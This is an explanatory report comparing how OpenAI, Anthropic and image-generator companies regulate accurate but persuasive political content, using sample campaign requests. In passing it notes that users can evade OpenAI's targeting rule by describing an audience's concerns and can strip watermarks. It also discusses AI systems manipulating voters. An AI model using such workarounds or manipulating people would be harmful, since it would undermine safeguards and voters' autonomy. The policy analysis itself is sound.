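# Policies for image and text generators on persuasive political content that is not false

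## What is persuasive political content that is not false, and who decides whether an AI makes it?

Persuasive political content is text, images, audio or video made to move people towards or away from a candidate, party, ballot measure or policy. Familiar forms include speeches, leaflets, posters and television advertisements. Campaigns can now also make such content with a generator, an AI system that produces these media on request. Much of what they generate contains no false claim. It persuades by stirring a feeling, showing a candidate at her best, or tailoring the message to the recipient, all of which campaigners did long before AI.

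The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a count by US academics who track election advertising, identified at least 164 political advertisements that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, up from 33 in May. Sponsors had spent just under $80 million on them. The researchers call the figure an undercount, partly because no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose their use of AI. Of the advertisements they found, 69% carried no disclaimer. The count includes both deepfakes (realistic AI media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not) and other AI visuals, so it does not show how many of the advertisements misled anyone. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported that many candidates use AI to boost their own image and to portray opponents unfavourably,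 both of which they can do without making a false statement.

Four other practices are closely related. Disinformation is the deliberate spread of false claims. Impersonation makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Hidden sponsorship conceals who is speaking, for instance by inventing citizens who endorse a candidate. All three are deceptive because they cause someone to hold a false belief. Voter suppression, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls demobilization, can also use true statements. For example, an accurate report of three-hour queues, sent only to districts that favour the other side, may keep voters at home.

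AI companies treat these practices as offences in their own right. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists election interference, demobilization and deception about the origin of AI content. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists deceptive campaigns, fake digital content, voter fraud and misleading information about voting among the forbidden uses of Claude, the company's AI model. An accurate advertisement that frightens voters about a policy and carries its sponsor's real name falls under none of these offences. It may still count as manipulation, which is influence that is wrong or suspect because of how it works on a person, even when nothing in it is false. Philosophers dispute the exact definition.

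### Three techniques

Emotional framing means presenting accurate material in a way that arouses feelings such as fear, anger, pride or hope. If burglaries in a town rose by 8% last year, a campaign could print that figure in a table. To frighten viewers, it could instead show the figure in a video of a child's bedroom at night, with broken glass on the carpet and the door handle turning.

Idealized imagery makes a candidate, a place or a future look better than life without stating anything false. Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, describes a largely AI-generated video in which a likeness of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, boxes President Trump while a narrator praises Gottheimer for fighting for people all his life. Hardly anyone will believe that the bout took place. (The border with impersonation is thin here, since the video shows two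 real men doing something they never did. Only the obviousness of the metaphor keeps it from deceiving.)

Microtargeting means using data about narrow groups or single voters to choose or adapt messages for them. A party defending a new rail line might send commuters a leaflet about journey times and pensioners a leaflet about free travel. Both leaflets are accurate, and neither group sees what the other received.

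Campaigns can combine emotional framing and microtargeting in a single request. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published description of how its models should answer, includes an example in which a user asks for posts that stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by focusing on their economic anxieties. Such posts could use both techniques and still all be true.

### Why "not false" is harder to apply to pictures

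A fact-checker can test a sentence by identifying what it claims and checking whether that is true. A picture of a candidate in front of a busy factory is harder to test. It might suggest that she visited the factory, that she cares about industry, or that she saved the jobs inside. Pictures have no equivalent of "because" or "therefore", so the viewer supplies the connection. LibreTexts' *Syntactic Indeterminacy*, a page from an open textbook, is named for this looseness. It quotes the communication scholar Paul Messaris on why the looseness is useful to advertisers, who can imply something "while avoiding the consequences of saying it in words". One of its examples is political advertising that shows a candidate alongside good or bad events.

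A photograph, or a picture that looks like one, also implies much more firmly that the scene took place. *How to Do Things with Pictures* sets out a way to test this from the philosopher Bennett. A label works like a name and a picture works like a description, so the two together can be true or false, as a sentence can. The pairing can be false because the label is wrong, as when someone puts the name of one beach under a photograph of another, or because the picture is wrong, as when the beach exists but does not look like that. Digital imaging made wrong pictures much easier to produce, as the same text notes, and generators have made them easier still.

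In a case from Nigeria, a short caption was enough for users of X to read an AI-generated image as a factual claim. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the presidential media aide Dada Olusegun allegedly posted an AI-generated image of a vast crowd in November 2026, the day after a campaign rally for President Bola Tinubu in Plateau State. The caption was "Plateau State for PBAT", a short form of the president's name and title. It gave no attendance figure and did not explicitly claim that the picture showed the rally. Users took the post as a claim about turnout and replied with footage of empty seats at the venue. On Bennett's account, they were right to read it that way, because the caption named a place and the picture showed a crowd that had not gathered there. A defender could reply that the caption was a slogan about support, not a claim about attendance.

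In the same month, Anika K (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Shared To Show INDIA Bloc's Rally at Ramlila Maidan* that a viral picture, shared as the crowd at an Indian opposition rally in Delhi, had been generated with OpenAI's technology. The person who requested the picture may have asked only for a crowd at a well-known site. The false claim could have been added later, in the text people posted with the picture, which an image generator has no access to.

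Theorists disagree over whether anyone can lie with a picture. In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) presented 623 participants with cases of insincere speech and insincere pictures, and the results indicated that the ordinary use of "lie" covers pictures. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2019) offers a reason based on deniability. In its example, Bert plans to go to a party after work but tells Anne only "I have to work late". If she later accuses him of lying, he can answer, pedantically but correctly, that he never said he would stay away. The post argues that someone who prints and distributes an edited photograph cannot make that defence. A campaign poster falls in between, because viewers may take a crowd on it as decoration or as a record of an event, depending partly on the poster's design.

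The reverse combination, true words in an invented scene, also occurs. In October 2025 Senate Republicans released an advertisement in which the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appears to say "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025) explains that the quotation came from a printed interview and that no footage of him saying it existed, so the Republicans made some with AI and put a small "AI generated" tag in the corner. Although the words were accurate, a viewer who missed the tag would believe they had watched him speak them, which makes the advertisement a case of impersonation. PolitiFact describes a similar series against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, that shows a lifelike Talarico in events that never happened.

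Scott Brennen, a researcher whom Jackson (2026) interviewed, argues that lawmakers worried about deceptive content should care about the deception, not whether AI, Photoshop or an actor produced it. This is a sensible test for pictures generally. A flattering image counts as "not false" as long as it doesn't lead its audience to believe in an event that never happened. But whether it does depends on the caption, the style and the audience, and a generator may have no information about any of them when it makes the image.

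### Who can stop a request

Five kinds of control stand between a campaign's request and a voter, and different people run them.

Legislatures, regulators and courts set the law, which mostly binds whoever publishes the generated content. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that 28 US states had passed legislation on AI in political advertisements by March 2026. Most of these states require disclosure rather than banning the use of AI.

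A usage policy is a company's rules for what people may do with its AI. The company enforces them through warnings, blocks and account bans. The rules can cover conduct outside the conversation, such as mass distribution. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, for instance, bars "scaled campaign messaging", the company's term for campaign content that someone makes or distributes in volume for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restriction applies to all users, not only official campaigns.

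A behaviour specification is a company's published description of how its model should answer, and the company trains the model towards it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which states that it plays a crucial role in training. When a request conflicts with the specification, the user sees a refusal or a counter-offer. One example in the Model Spec concerns a letter that would play on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer to draft a persuasive letter that does not target him personally.

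The weakness of this control is that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the output, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges. A model can recognise the letter to John for what it is, but not whether a general speech will go to one hall or, in forty edited versions, to forty mailing lists. OpenAI gives this limited knowledge as a reason for specific written rules, and it pairs the specification with usage policies, monitoring and enforcement.

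Automated filters are separate software that checks requests, outputs or patterns of use. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for signs of a policy violation, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. Filtering does not always lead to a refusal. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that requests for images of election interference, or images that may discourage voting, now produce cartoon-style illustrations, so that viewers are less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence.

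The platform that distributes the finished item, such as a social network, video site or broadcaster, comes last. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that YouTube attached an "Altered or synthetic content" notice to a parody that showed President Trump as a baby. Unlike the generator, a platform can see a post's caption and the account behind it. OpenAI embeds an invisible watermark in its images and adds signed metadata about their origin to help platforms recognise them, but *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that a determined user can remove these signals.

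Only the behaviour specification and the filters can act between a request and its output. The law, the usage policy and the platform's rules deter people beforehand or catch them afterwards. The controls also vary by firm. Anthropic offers no models that generate images, video or audio, so flattering pictures are hardly an issue for it. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

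### Persuading the user, and helping the user persuade

A chatbot can itself persuade a voter who asks it about an election. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to prevent this. OpenAI designs its models not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them, and Anthropic trains Claude to help people reach their own conclusions. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a warning sign from Claude's constitution: influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. Most political conversations give little occasion for open advocacy. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Nearly half of the political requests led to an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

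When a campaign orders an advertisement, the user already knows what to argue, and the people the advertisement is meant to influence never see the conversation. Being open with the user about a fear appeal therefore protects nobody, because the campaign asked for it. The Model Spec distinguishes between persuading the user and writing persuasive content for the user. By default, the model stays objective with its own user, but it may write that user a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice.

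Another Model Spec example is a borderline case. A 41-year-old father of two daughters who leans towards Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The recommended answer gives neutral information on his interests and the general case for the rival, but does not tailor the persuasion to him, because if the model complied fully, anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate and get a script to use on them.

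KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes Convos, a product that lets a campaign create a personalized chatbot to promote its candidate. When a voter talks to such a chatbot, the model tries to persuade its own user on the campaign's behalf. OpenAI prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots.

### Three sample requests

Most campaign work is simpler than that. Someone asks a generator to help persuade other people. The requests below are invented but ordinary, and each illustrates a single technique.

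Request A is for emotional framing: "Write a one-minute video script about the closure of the county hospital, which our opponent voted for. Make it frightening. Use only the figures below." The figures are accurate and include the travel time to the nearest emergency department, which will rise from 10 minutes to 40. The request doesn't specify who will speak the words.

Request B is for idealized imagery: "Make a poster of our candidate on a stage in warm sunlight, in front of a huge cheering crowd." The candidate is real and has agreed to the use of her likeness, but no such crowd gathered. The poster will carry her name and a slogan, but no place or date.

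Request C is for microtargeting: "Here is our message on property tax, with descriptions of forty groups from the voter file. Write a version for each group." A voter file is a database of registered voters, to which campaigns add details such as age, neighbourhood and voting history. All forty versions use the same accurate facts, but each stresses what its group seems to care about, based on the data. Each voter receives one version.

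## What do OpenAI and Anthropic allow campaigns to do?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a campaign use its models to invent an endorsement, pose as a rival or misstate the date of an election. Their rules on honest campaign material differ. OpenAI restricts who the material is for and how much of it a campaign produces. Anthropic once banned campaign work altogether, but since 12 November 2026 what it allows has depended mainly on whether the material misleads anyone about its content or source. The forty property-tax messages in Request C would break two OpenAI rules, while Anthropic no longer has a rule against tailoring them.

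### OpenAI's first test: who is the message for?

OpenAI applies two tests, which it sets out in different documents and enforces by different means. The first is in the Model Spec and governs what the model should write. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids advice, instructions or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups" (OpenAI, 2025). The model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as the text doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate. The rule applies to content for any party or cause. OpenAI gives it the highest rank, "root", so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

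The forbidden requests that OpenAI lists under the rule suggest that it treats targeting a group as the sign of manipulation, even when the persuasion is honest. One asks how to turn Indian voters against their government. It mentions no trick or pressure, and the "group" is an electorate of nearly a billion people. Another asks for a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Only the remaining request, for an advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears of the Chinese Communist Party, names an emotional technique. In a comment on the rule, OpenAI says it is being cautious as its models become more persuasive, and is therefore restricting help with "strategies and messaging targeted at specific audiences".

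Four worked examples show how the model should respond. In the simplest, the model may write a speech for Candidate X, which OpenAI labels a general, untargeted endorsement.

The letter that plays on the insecurities of John, the user's neighbour, is unacceptable because it targets one person and exploits his weaknesses. The recommended refusal mentions both reasons.

The model refuses differently when asked for posts meant to stir anti-government feeling among 18 to 25-year-olds in Britain. It declines because the posts would influence a specific group's political views, and it doesn't mention the economic anxieties that the user wanted to exploit. In John's case, the model offered a persuasive letter without the personal targeting. Here it offers posts on personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience, which drops the political aim as well as the target. Under OpenAI's own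 rule, it could have offered anti-government posts for the general public.

In the last example, the 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about Candidate X. OpenAI marks full compliance as wrong, along with a flat "I can't help with that", which it considers unhelpful. The recommended answer comes close to what the rule forbids. It begins with AI policy and then turns to matters that might concern a parent of young daughters, because he mentioned both. The model uses his details to select information but not to shape the argument. This is a fine distinction, since choosing which true facts a voter sees is a large part of what Request C asks for.

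The rule also has an exception that a campaign could use. OpenAI lists the rule under "restricted content", a category in which the model may still translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that the user supplies, as long as it adds no new forbidden material. On a literal reading, a party could ask the model to fix the grammar in its own letter to young voters or translate the letter into Welsh. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has a text gains little from a reworked copy.

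*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, already lists the rule among those that take precedence over any developer or user request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that deals with teenagers, false premises and clarity about the model's capabilities, along with "a few other small changes and copy edits". The listed changes don't include political persuasion, so the October 2025 rule appears to stand.

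### OpenAI's second test: how much, and who delivers it?

The second test governs what customers do with the output. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "political campaigning", lobbying, election interference and demobilization. A help page narrows "political campaigning" to scaled campaign messaging. Without that page, the wording would rule out even the speech for Candidate X. OpenAI adds there that the advocacy may be "direct or implied", so a campaign can't escape the rule by leaving out the words "vote for".

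The narrower reading of OpenAI's rules goes back to 2023. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes rules from March of that year against producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at specific demographics or building campaign chatbots. They included an exemption for grassroots advocacy groups that the current rules lack. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, telling the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools, but "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow".

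Under OpenAI's help page, campaign staff may use its models for memos, event logistics, budgets, coding, cybersecurity and legal compliance, and to summarise research and polling for internal use. They may also analyse data to study trends or develop policy. Some permitted tasks involve persuasion directly. The model may help someone draft or edit speeches, scripts and talking points, and suggest slogans and themes, as long as a person will deliver them.

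The prohibited list covers most of the ways in which a campaign reaches voters without a speaker:

- emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls and push notifications
- social media posts, comments and personalised advertisements
- messages for individuals or segments of the electorate
- decisions about which voter or donor should receive which message
- chatbots that talk to voters, donors or the media on the campaign's behalf
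- fake endorsements, testimonials and letters from voters

Campaigns may not connect messaging content to outside distribution tools either.

The ban on segmented messages applies "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI is less strict about high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and medicine, which it forbids automating only when no human reviews them. A reviewer can catch mistakes there, but all forty versions of the property-tax message may be free of mistakes, and each voter would still see only one after a reviewer approved them. Using OpenAI's models to sort voters into the forty groups could also breach the same policy, which forbids classifying individuals by their behaviour or personal traits.

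OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". It advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts scaled content or automates its distribution, which is little help with a single item. The model may help write a televised speech that reaches millions of people, but not a campaign text message to 200 supporters. The examples make more sense as a line between words that a person will speak and material that the campaign sends or shows to voters. Request A, the frightening script about the hospital, could fall on either side. It is a permitted script if the candidate reads it aloud at a meeting, but it looks more like an asset in a scaled campaign if the campaign pays to show it across the county as an online advertisement.

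OpenAI has given only provisional reasons for these limits. In an earlier statement, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, it said it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" and would not allow applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. Now it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Research could in principle settle the earlier concern, but nobody has said how to tell when society has adapted.

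A request can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. The letter to John is not produced at scale, but the model should still refuse to write it. An email urging every voter in a state to back Candidate X doesn't single out a group, so the Model Spec's targeting rule gives the model no reason to refuse. Making the email for distribution would still break the usage policy.

### Political advertisements and the Preparedness Framework

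ChatGPT also carries advertising, so OpenAI distributes content as well as making it. OpenAI does not accept political advertisements on its platform "this cycle", which it describes as consistent with its rule on scaled advocacy. Because of this policy, the company does not have to judge whether each advertisement is true. The policy also keeps paid persuasion off a service that people consult about how to vote. But it excludes accurate advertisements too, and little-known candidates probably need paid advertising more than incumbents, who get more free press coverage.

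In a less visible change, OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to decide whether a new model poses severe risks. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company graded models on persuasion as well as on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. The revised version covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit. It planned to rely instead on the Model Spec, its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and to keep studying how persuasive its models were.

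Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded the deepfake-detection group TrueMedia, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher, whom the magazine did not name, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, partly because it is hard to test for before release.

That defence depends on enforcement, and the Mozilla Foundation had already reported making personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Usage rules also don't replace capability tests, which measure how much damage customers could do if they ignored the rules. OpenAI's decision to drop its release test for persuasion is hard to reconcile with its reason for banning campaigning, which was that it did not yet know how persuasive its tools could be.

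### How Anthropic moved from a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

Anthropic started with a broader rule than OpenAI's and relaxed it in two steps. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, barred businesses from "political campaigning or lobbying". This covered creating targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, as well as political advocacy and lobbying. The clause was in a list of prohibited business uses, so it did not apply to a private citizen who wanted help with a letter to a newspaper.

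Under the next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June 2024, no user could "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", or ask for votes or donations. Taken literally, this ruled out the speech for Candidate X, the hospital script and a student's essay in favour of rent control, however accurate they were. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) described the change as giving "greater clarity" to the company's definitions of lobbying and campaigning, but the words "issue or position" and the extension to all users went beyond clarification. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) repeated the ban a month before the presidential election.

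The first relaxation came in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August and effective from 15 September. Anthropic wrote that a broad ban had seemed appropriate while the effect of AI-generated content on democratic processes was unknown. It still regarded those risks as serious, but users had complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. It would now prohibit only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved "voter and campaign targeting".

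*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the targeting clause, which barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic had summed up the activity it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive". "Invasive" fits targeting, and suggests that Anthropic objected to what the campaign knows about the voter, whatever the message contains. The clause was narrower than OpenAI's rule. It would probably have allowed a leaflet for all pensioners, which doesn't require a profile of any individual. Request C was harder to classify, because it addresses groups but derives them from a file of individual voters.

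The second relaxation removed this clause. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, presents the change under the heading "Refocusing our elections section", as the latest in a series of refinements to its political restrictions. Lifting a ban changes what campaigns may do, so this is more than a clarification of existing rules, which is how the company describes most of the updates. The new policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the US midterm elections, so campaigns in those elections worked under the old clause.

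Two other changes could affect campaigns. As Rijo reports, Anthropic no longer treats automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use. The earlier policy listed such content under media and journalism and required human review and disclosure of AI. The written enforcement terms, however, are now stricter, because Anthropic may act when it suspects a violation, not only when it learns of one. They also list a warning as a possible response, which the earlier policy did not mention.

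### What Anthropic still forbids

The longest set of remaining rules concerns false identities and hidden sponsors. Anthropic had caught private companies, state-run media and official propaganda departments using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. It already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new policy puts them in one section that applies to both political and commercial campaigns.

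Under that section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, nobody may use Claude to create fake people or organisations that mislead the public about how widely a view is held. Users may not hide who is paying for a message, or disguise its common source by spreading it through supposedly independent outlets. They also may not plant material for search engines and AI systems to find if it misrepresents who wrote it. These rules apply even when every claim is accurate. For example, a campaign would break them by publishing a true story about the hospital closure on ten websites made to look like unconnected local newspapers.

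A separate section of Anthropic's policy, on elections, forbids false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies and voting, and content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or news outlet. Another clause forbids mass automated calls and messages to voters, but only if they "conceal their artificial origin". Anthropic does not explain whether failing to disclose that origin counts as concealing it. The clause on fabricated statements and synthetic media refers to media "not disclosed as synthetic", so Anthropic may have chosen the looser word "conceal" for bulk messages deliberately. If so, a campaign could send 100,000 Claude-written emails under its own name without mentioning Claude.

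Anthropic's rule on voter suppression is similarly limited to efforts to lower turnout or discourage participation "through deception or intimidation". The accurate report of three-hour queues, sent only to selected voters, involves neither. OpenAI's usage policy bans demobilization without this qualification, so it is broader on this point.

Anthropic has removed its targeting clause, but it still forbids misusing private information and monitoring people's online activities or associations without their consent. A campaign that tracked named voters on social media to tailor its appeals would probably break the monitoring rule. Another privacy clause prohibits combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Ordinary campaign targeting is no longer a prohibited use, so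 the clause doesn't stop a firm from compiling profiles for that purpose.

One Anthropic provision might still apply to content that deceives nobody. It prohibits products or services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". Listing "manipulative" separately from "deceptive" implies that a technique can be wrong even if it involves no falsehood. The 2024 policy had almost the same clause, so it has remained through both relaxations.

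The clause would still be hard to apply to an ordinary campaign request. It covers a product or service, such as a chatbot that wears down wavering voters over many conversations, and a single advertisement may be neither. Someone would also have to show that the technique impaired the audience's decisions, even though all persuasion aims to influence them. Anthropic does not define "manipulative", and it puts the clause in its section on fraud and predatory practices, next to phishing and pyramid schemes, rather than with its election rules. OpenAI's usage policy more broadly bans using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but it does not define manipulation either.

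### Emotional appeals in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's usage policy sets limits for customers, while its constitution guides Claude's own conduct. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational judgement, but it may appeal to their emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

This standard would allow the hospital script, because a 40-minute journey to an emergency department is a real consequence of the closure and fear is a reasonable response to it. The burglary video is more doubtful. Its figure is also correct, but the turning door handle suggests that the viewer's own child is in danger tonight, a fear out of proportion to an 8% rise in burglaries across the town.

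This standard, though, concerns how Claude itself influences people. Under the constitution, writing persuasively at a user's request does not count as lying, because the honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, and both Claude and the user know that a commissioned speech is advocacy. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. Claude is meant to decide whether to help a user influence somebody else by weighing the possible harm against the benefits of helping.

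Anthropic's constitution thus leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's Model Spec does. It has no equivalent of the Model Spec's root-level ban on political content for a particular demographic group. Claude could decline to write a cruel letter to John because of the harm to him, but it has no fixed instruction to refuse to write a leaflet because it addresses pensioners.

### Where the two companies now differ

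The table compares how the written rules treat six campaign tasks. In every row except the last, the message is assumed to be factually accurate.

| Task | May a campaign use ChatGPT? | May a campaign use Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a speech for a general audience, which the candidate will deliver | Yes | Yes |
| Write one email and send it to every voter | No, this is scaled messaging | Yes, unless it conceals its artificial origin |
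| Write forty versions for forty groups | No, this fails both tests | Yes, within the rules on deception and privacy |
| Run a chatbot that argues for the candidate | No | Yes, unless it poses as a human |
| Report long queues only to the opponent's districts | No, this is demobilization | Apparently yes |
| Invent testimonials from citizens | No | No |

The two companies agree on the first and last rows. For the rows in between, OpenAI refuses some material that is not deceptive, such as an accurate leaflet for pensioners that names its sponsor. Its rules stem from worries about persuasive power, which could grow with the volume and tailoring of messages even if every word were true. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a similar reason for its earlier ban, citing the unknown risks of AI-generated content. Its current rules mostly protect voters' ability to know who is speaking and whether the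 claims are true.

Neither company has a rule against frightening people. OpenAI's rules object to emotional messages that exploit the fears of a particular person or group, but a speech that alarms the whole country can be allowed. Anthropic's policy covers emotional content only through its clause on impaired decision-making, if at all. The two sets of rules therefore treat emotional appeals to the general public in much the same way, though their principles differ.

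The two companies' rules also differ in what a model can check. A model can apply OpenAI's targeting rule when a request names its audience, such as 18 to 25-year-olds, but a user can get round the rule by describing the readers' concerns instead. Hidden sponsorship usually happens after the conversation with Claude, when someone publishes the text under a false name, so the conversation may contain no sign of it. Anthropic's rules therefore depend more on detecting patterns across accounts, as OpenAI's rule on scale does.

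Each company's rules bind only its own customers. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can take the same voter file and forty groups to Anthropic, which had its own clause against personalised targeting until November 2026.

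## What do image generators and other AI companies allow?

Anthropic has no image model, so a campaign that wants the poster in Request B, which shows its candidate in front of a cheering crowd, must use another company's. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that its ban on scaled campaign messaging covers images and video. The other companies have different rules. Midjourney forbids all campaign images, and Meta forbids campaigners to use its AI assistant. Google forbids only deception. Microsoft's rules vary by product, and one of them forbids pictures of politicians even if they have agreed to appear. The rules of xAI, Adobe and Runway do not mention politics. None of these seven companies has a rule against making a candidate look good.

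### Midjourney and Meta bar campaign use

Midjourney makes pictures from written descriptions. Its undated *Community Guidelines* forbid images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". Separate rules address misinformation, deception and misleading people about an image's source, so the campaign rule must cover honest pictures too. It applies even to images that users keep private. Request B clearly breaks the rule, as does a voter who makes one picture to win over some friends before an election.

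Midjourney tightened its handling of political images in 2024. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes the founder, David Holz, on having to "put our foot down on it a bit", and suggests that the company did not want to police which political speech was acceptable. A complete ban spares it from judging whether each campaign picture misleads anyone, which would take many people, and Midjourney describes itself in its guidelines as a small team.

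Meta has a less prominent ban in the terms for its AI products. The terms, as quoted by TechRound (2026), forbid users to solicit content for "regulated activities (including but not limited to political campaigning or lobbying)". The clause also covers medical, financial and legal advice. It has no exception for truthful material, so on its face it rules out all three sample requests. Meta has since cut its list of prohibited activities from 14 entries to 8, according to *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, a newsletter item from Somantix Ledger. The campaigning clause was not among the six deleted entries, which concerned practices such as predictive policing and emotion recognition at work.

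Meta is much more permissive as a distributor. It sells political advertising on Facebook and Instagram, including advertisements that campaigns made with AI. Meta (2026) requires political advertisers to get authorisation and add a "paid for by" disclaimer, and it keeps their advertisements in a public library for seven years. They must also disclose their use of AI "in certain cases". Meta accepts no new political advertisements in the last week of a US campaign, because opponents may not have time to contest new claims. A campaign that can't make the poster with Meta's assistant can therefore make one elsewhere and pay Meta to show it.

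This split dates to at least November 2023, when Meta barred political advertisers from its generative advertising tools, according to BusinessLIVE's *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ad tools* (2023). At that time, Meta's assistant also refused to make photorealistic images of public figures.

### Google bars deception

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, covers generative AI in every Google product that refers to the policy. It has no rule on political campaigns. It forbids misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes", impersonation without explicit disclosure, and passing off AI content as the work of a human alone. Each of these prohibitions ends with the words "in order to deceive".

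That phrase makes the user's purpose decisive. The campaign in Request B breaks no rule if it wants the crowd as decoration, but it breaks one if it wants the same picture to make voters think that thousands of people turned out. Google's systems have access to the prompt and the image but usually have no evidence of the purpose. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement.

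Requests A and C contain even less that Google's rules might prohibit. The hospital script contains accurate figures. The forty property-tax messages could break the policy if the campaign used personal data without legally required consent, but the policy doesn't prohibit tailoring itself. Google also says it may make exceptions for artistic or educational work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

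### xAI, Adobe and Runway leave politics out

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took the name SpaceXAI in 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026), and its acceptable use policy now appears under the name SpaceXSI. The version in force from 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026) does not mention elections or campaigns, which fits Bernard's finding that the company had no clear election policy. Several general rules could still apply to campaign work. Users may not deceptively impersonate a real person, fabricate endorsements or evidence, create fake accounts, or mislead others about their use of AI. They also may not portray anyone in a "false light", a term from US privacy law for a misleading portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. An attack on an opponent could fall under that rule, but a flattering poster of a willing candidate almost certainly would not.

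Adobe (2026), the maker of Photoshop, has a similar rule. Its guidelines of 15 May 2026 forbid users of its generative features to spread "misleading, fraudulent, or deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm". Read literally, the rule covers only content that is both deceptive and potentially harmful. An image of an invented crowd that some viewers take for a real one would meet the first condition, but people could disagree about whether it meets the second.

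The video generation company Runway (2026) bars impersonation and deliberately misleading others. Its policy, last updated on 6 March, also bars using another person's image, video or audio without their permission, and makes no exception for public figures or satire.

A consent rule like Runway's protects people from unwanted portrayals, but it also makes praise easier to produce than criticism, because candidates readily consent to pictures that glorify them but seldom to pictures that mock them. The rule doesn't prohibit the poster in Request B, because the candidate has agreed to the use of her likeness. The Gottheimer boxing video would break the rule if the campaign had used Runway without President Trump's permission, even though the video fools hardly anyone.

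### Microsoft's rules depend on the product

Microsoft's consumer rule, in its *Policies*, prohibits "deceptive generative AI election content", including media that deceptively fake or alter a candidate's appearance, voice or actions. A poster of a rally would comply if nobody mistook it for a photograph.

Microsoft has a separate code of conduct for business customers, and version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025, is much stricter about likenesses. Customers may not use its AI services to imitate how politicians or public officials look or sound, "even with their consent", though they may impersonate anyone else who explicitly agrees. Microsoft gives no reason for treating politicians differently, but a fake that a candidate approved might still mislead voters. The rule applies even if nobody is misled. It rules out Request B as written, but a campaign could still order a picture of a sunlit town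 with no politician in it.

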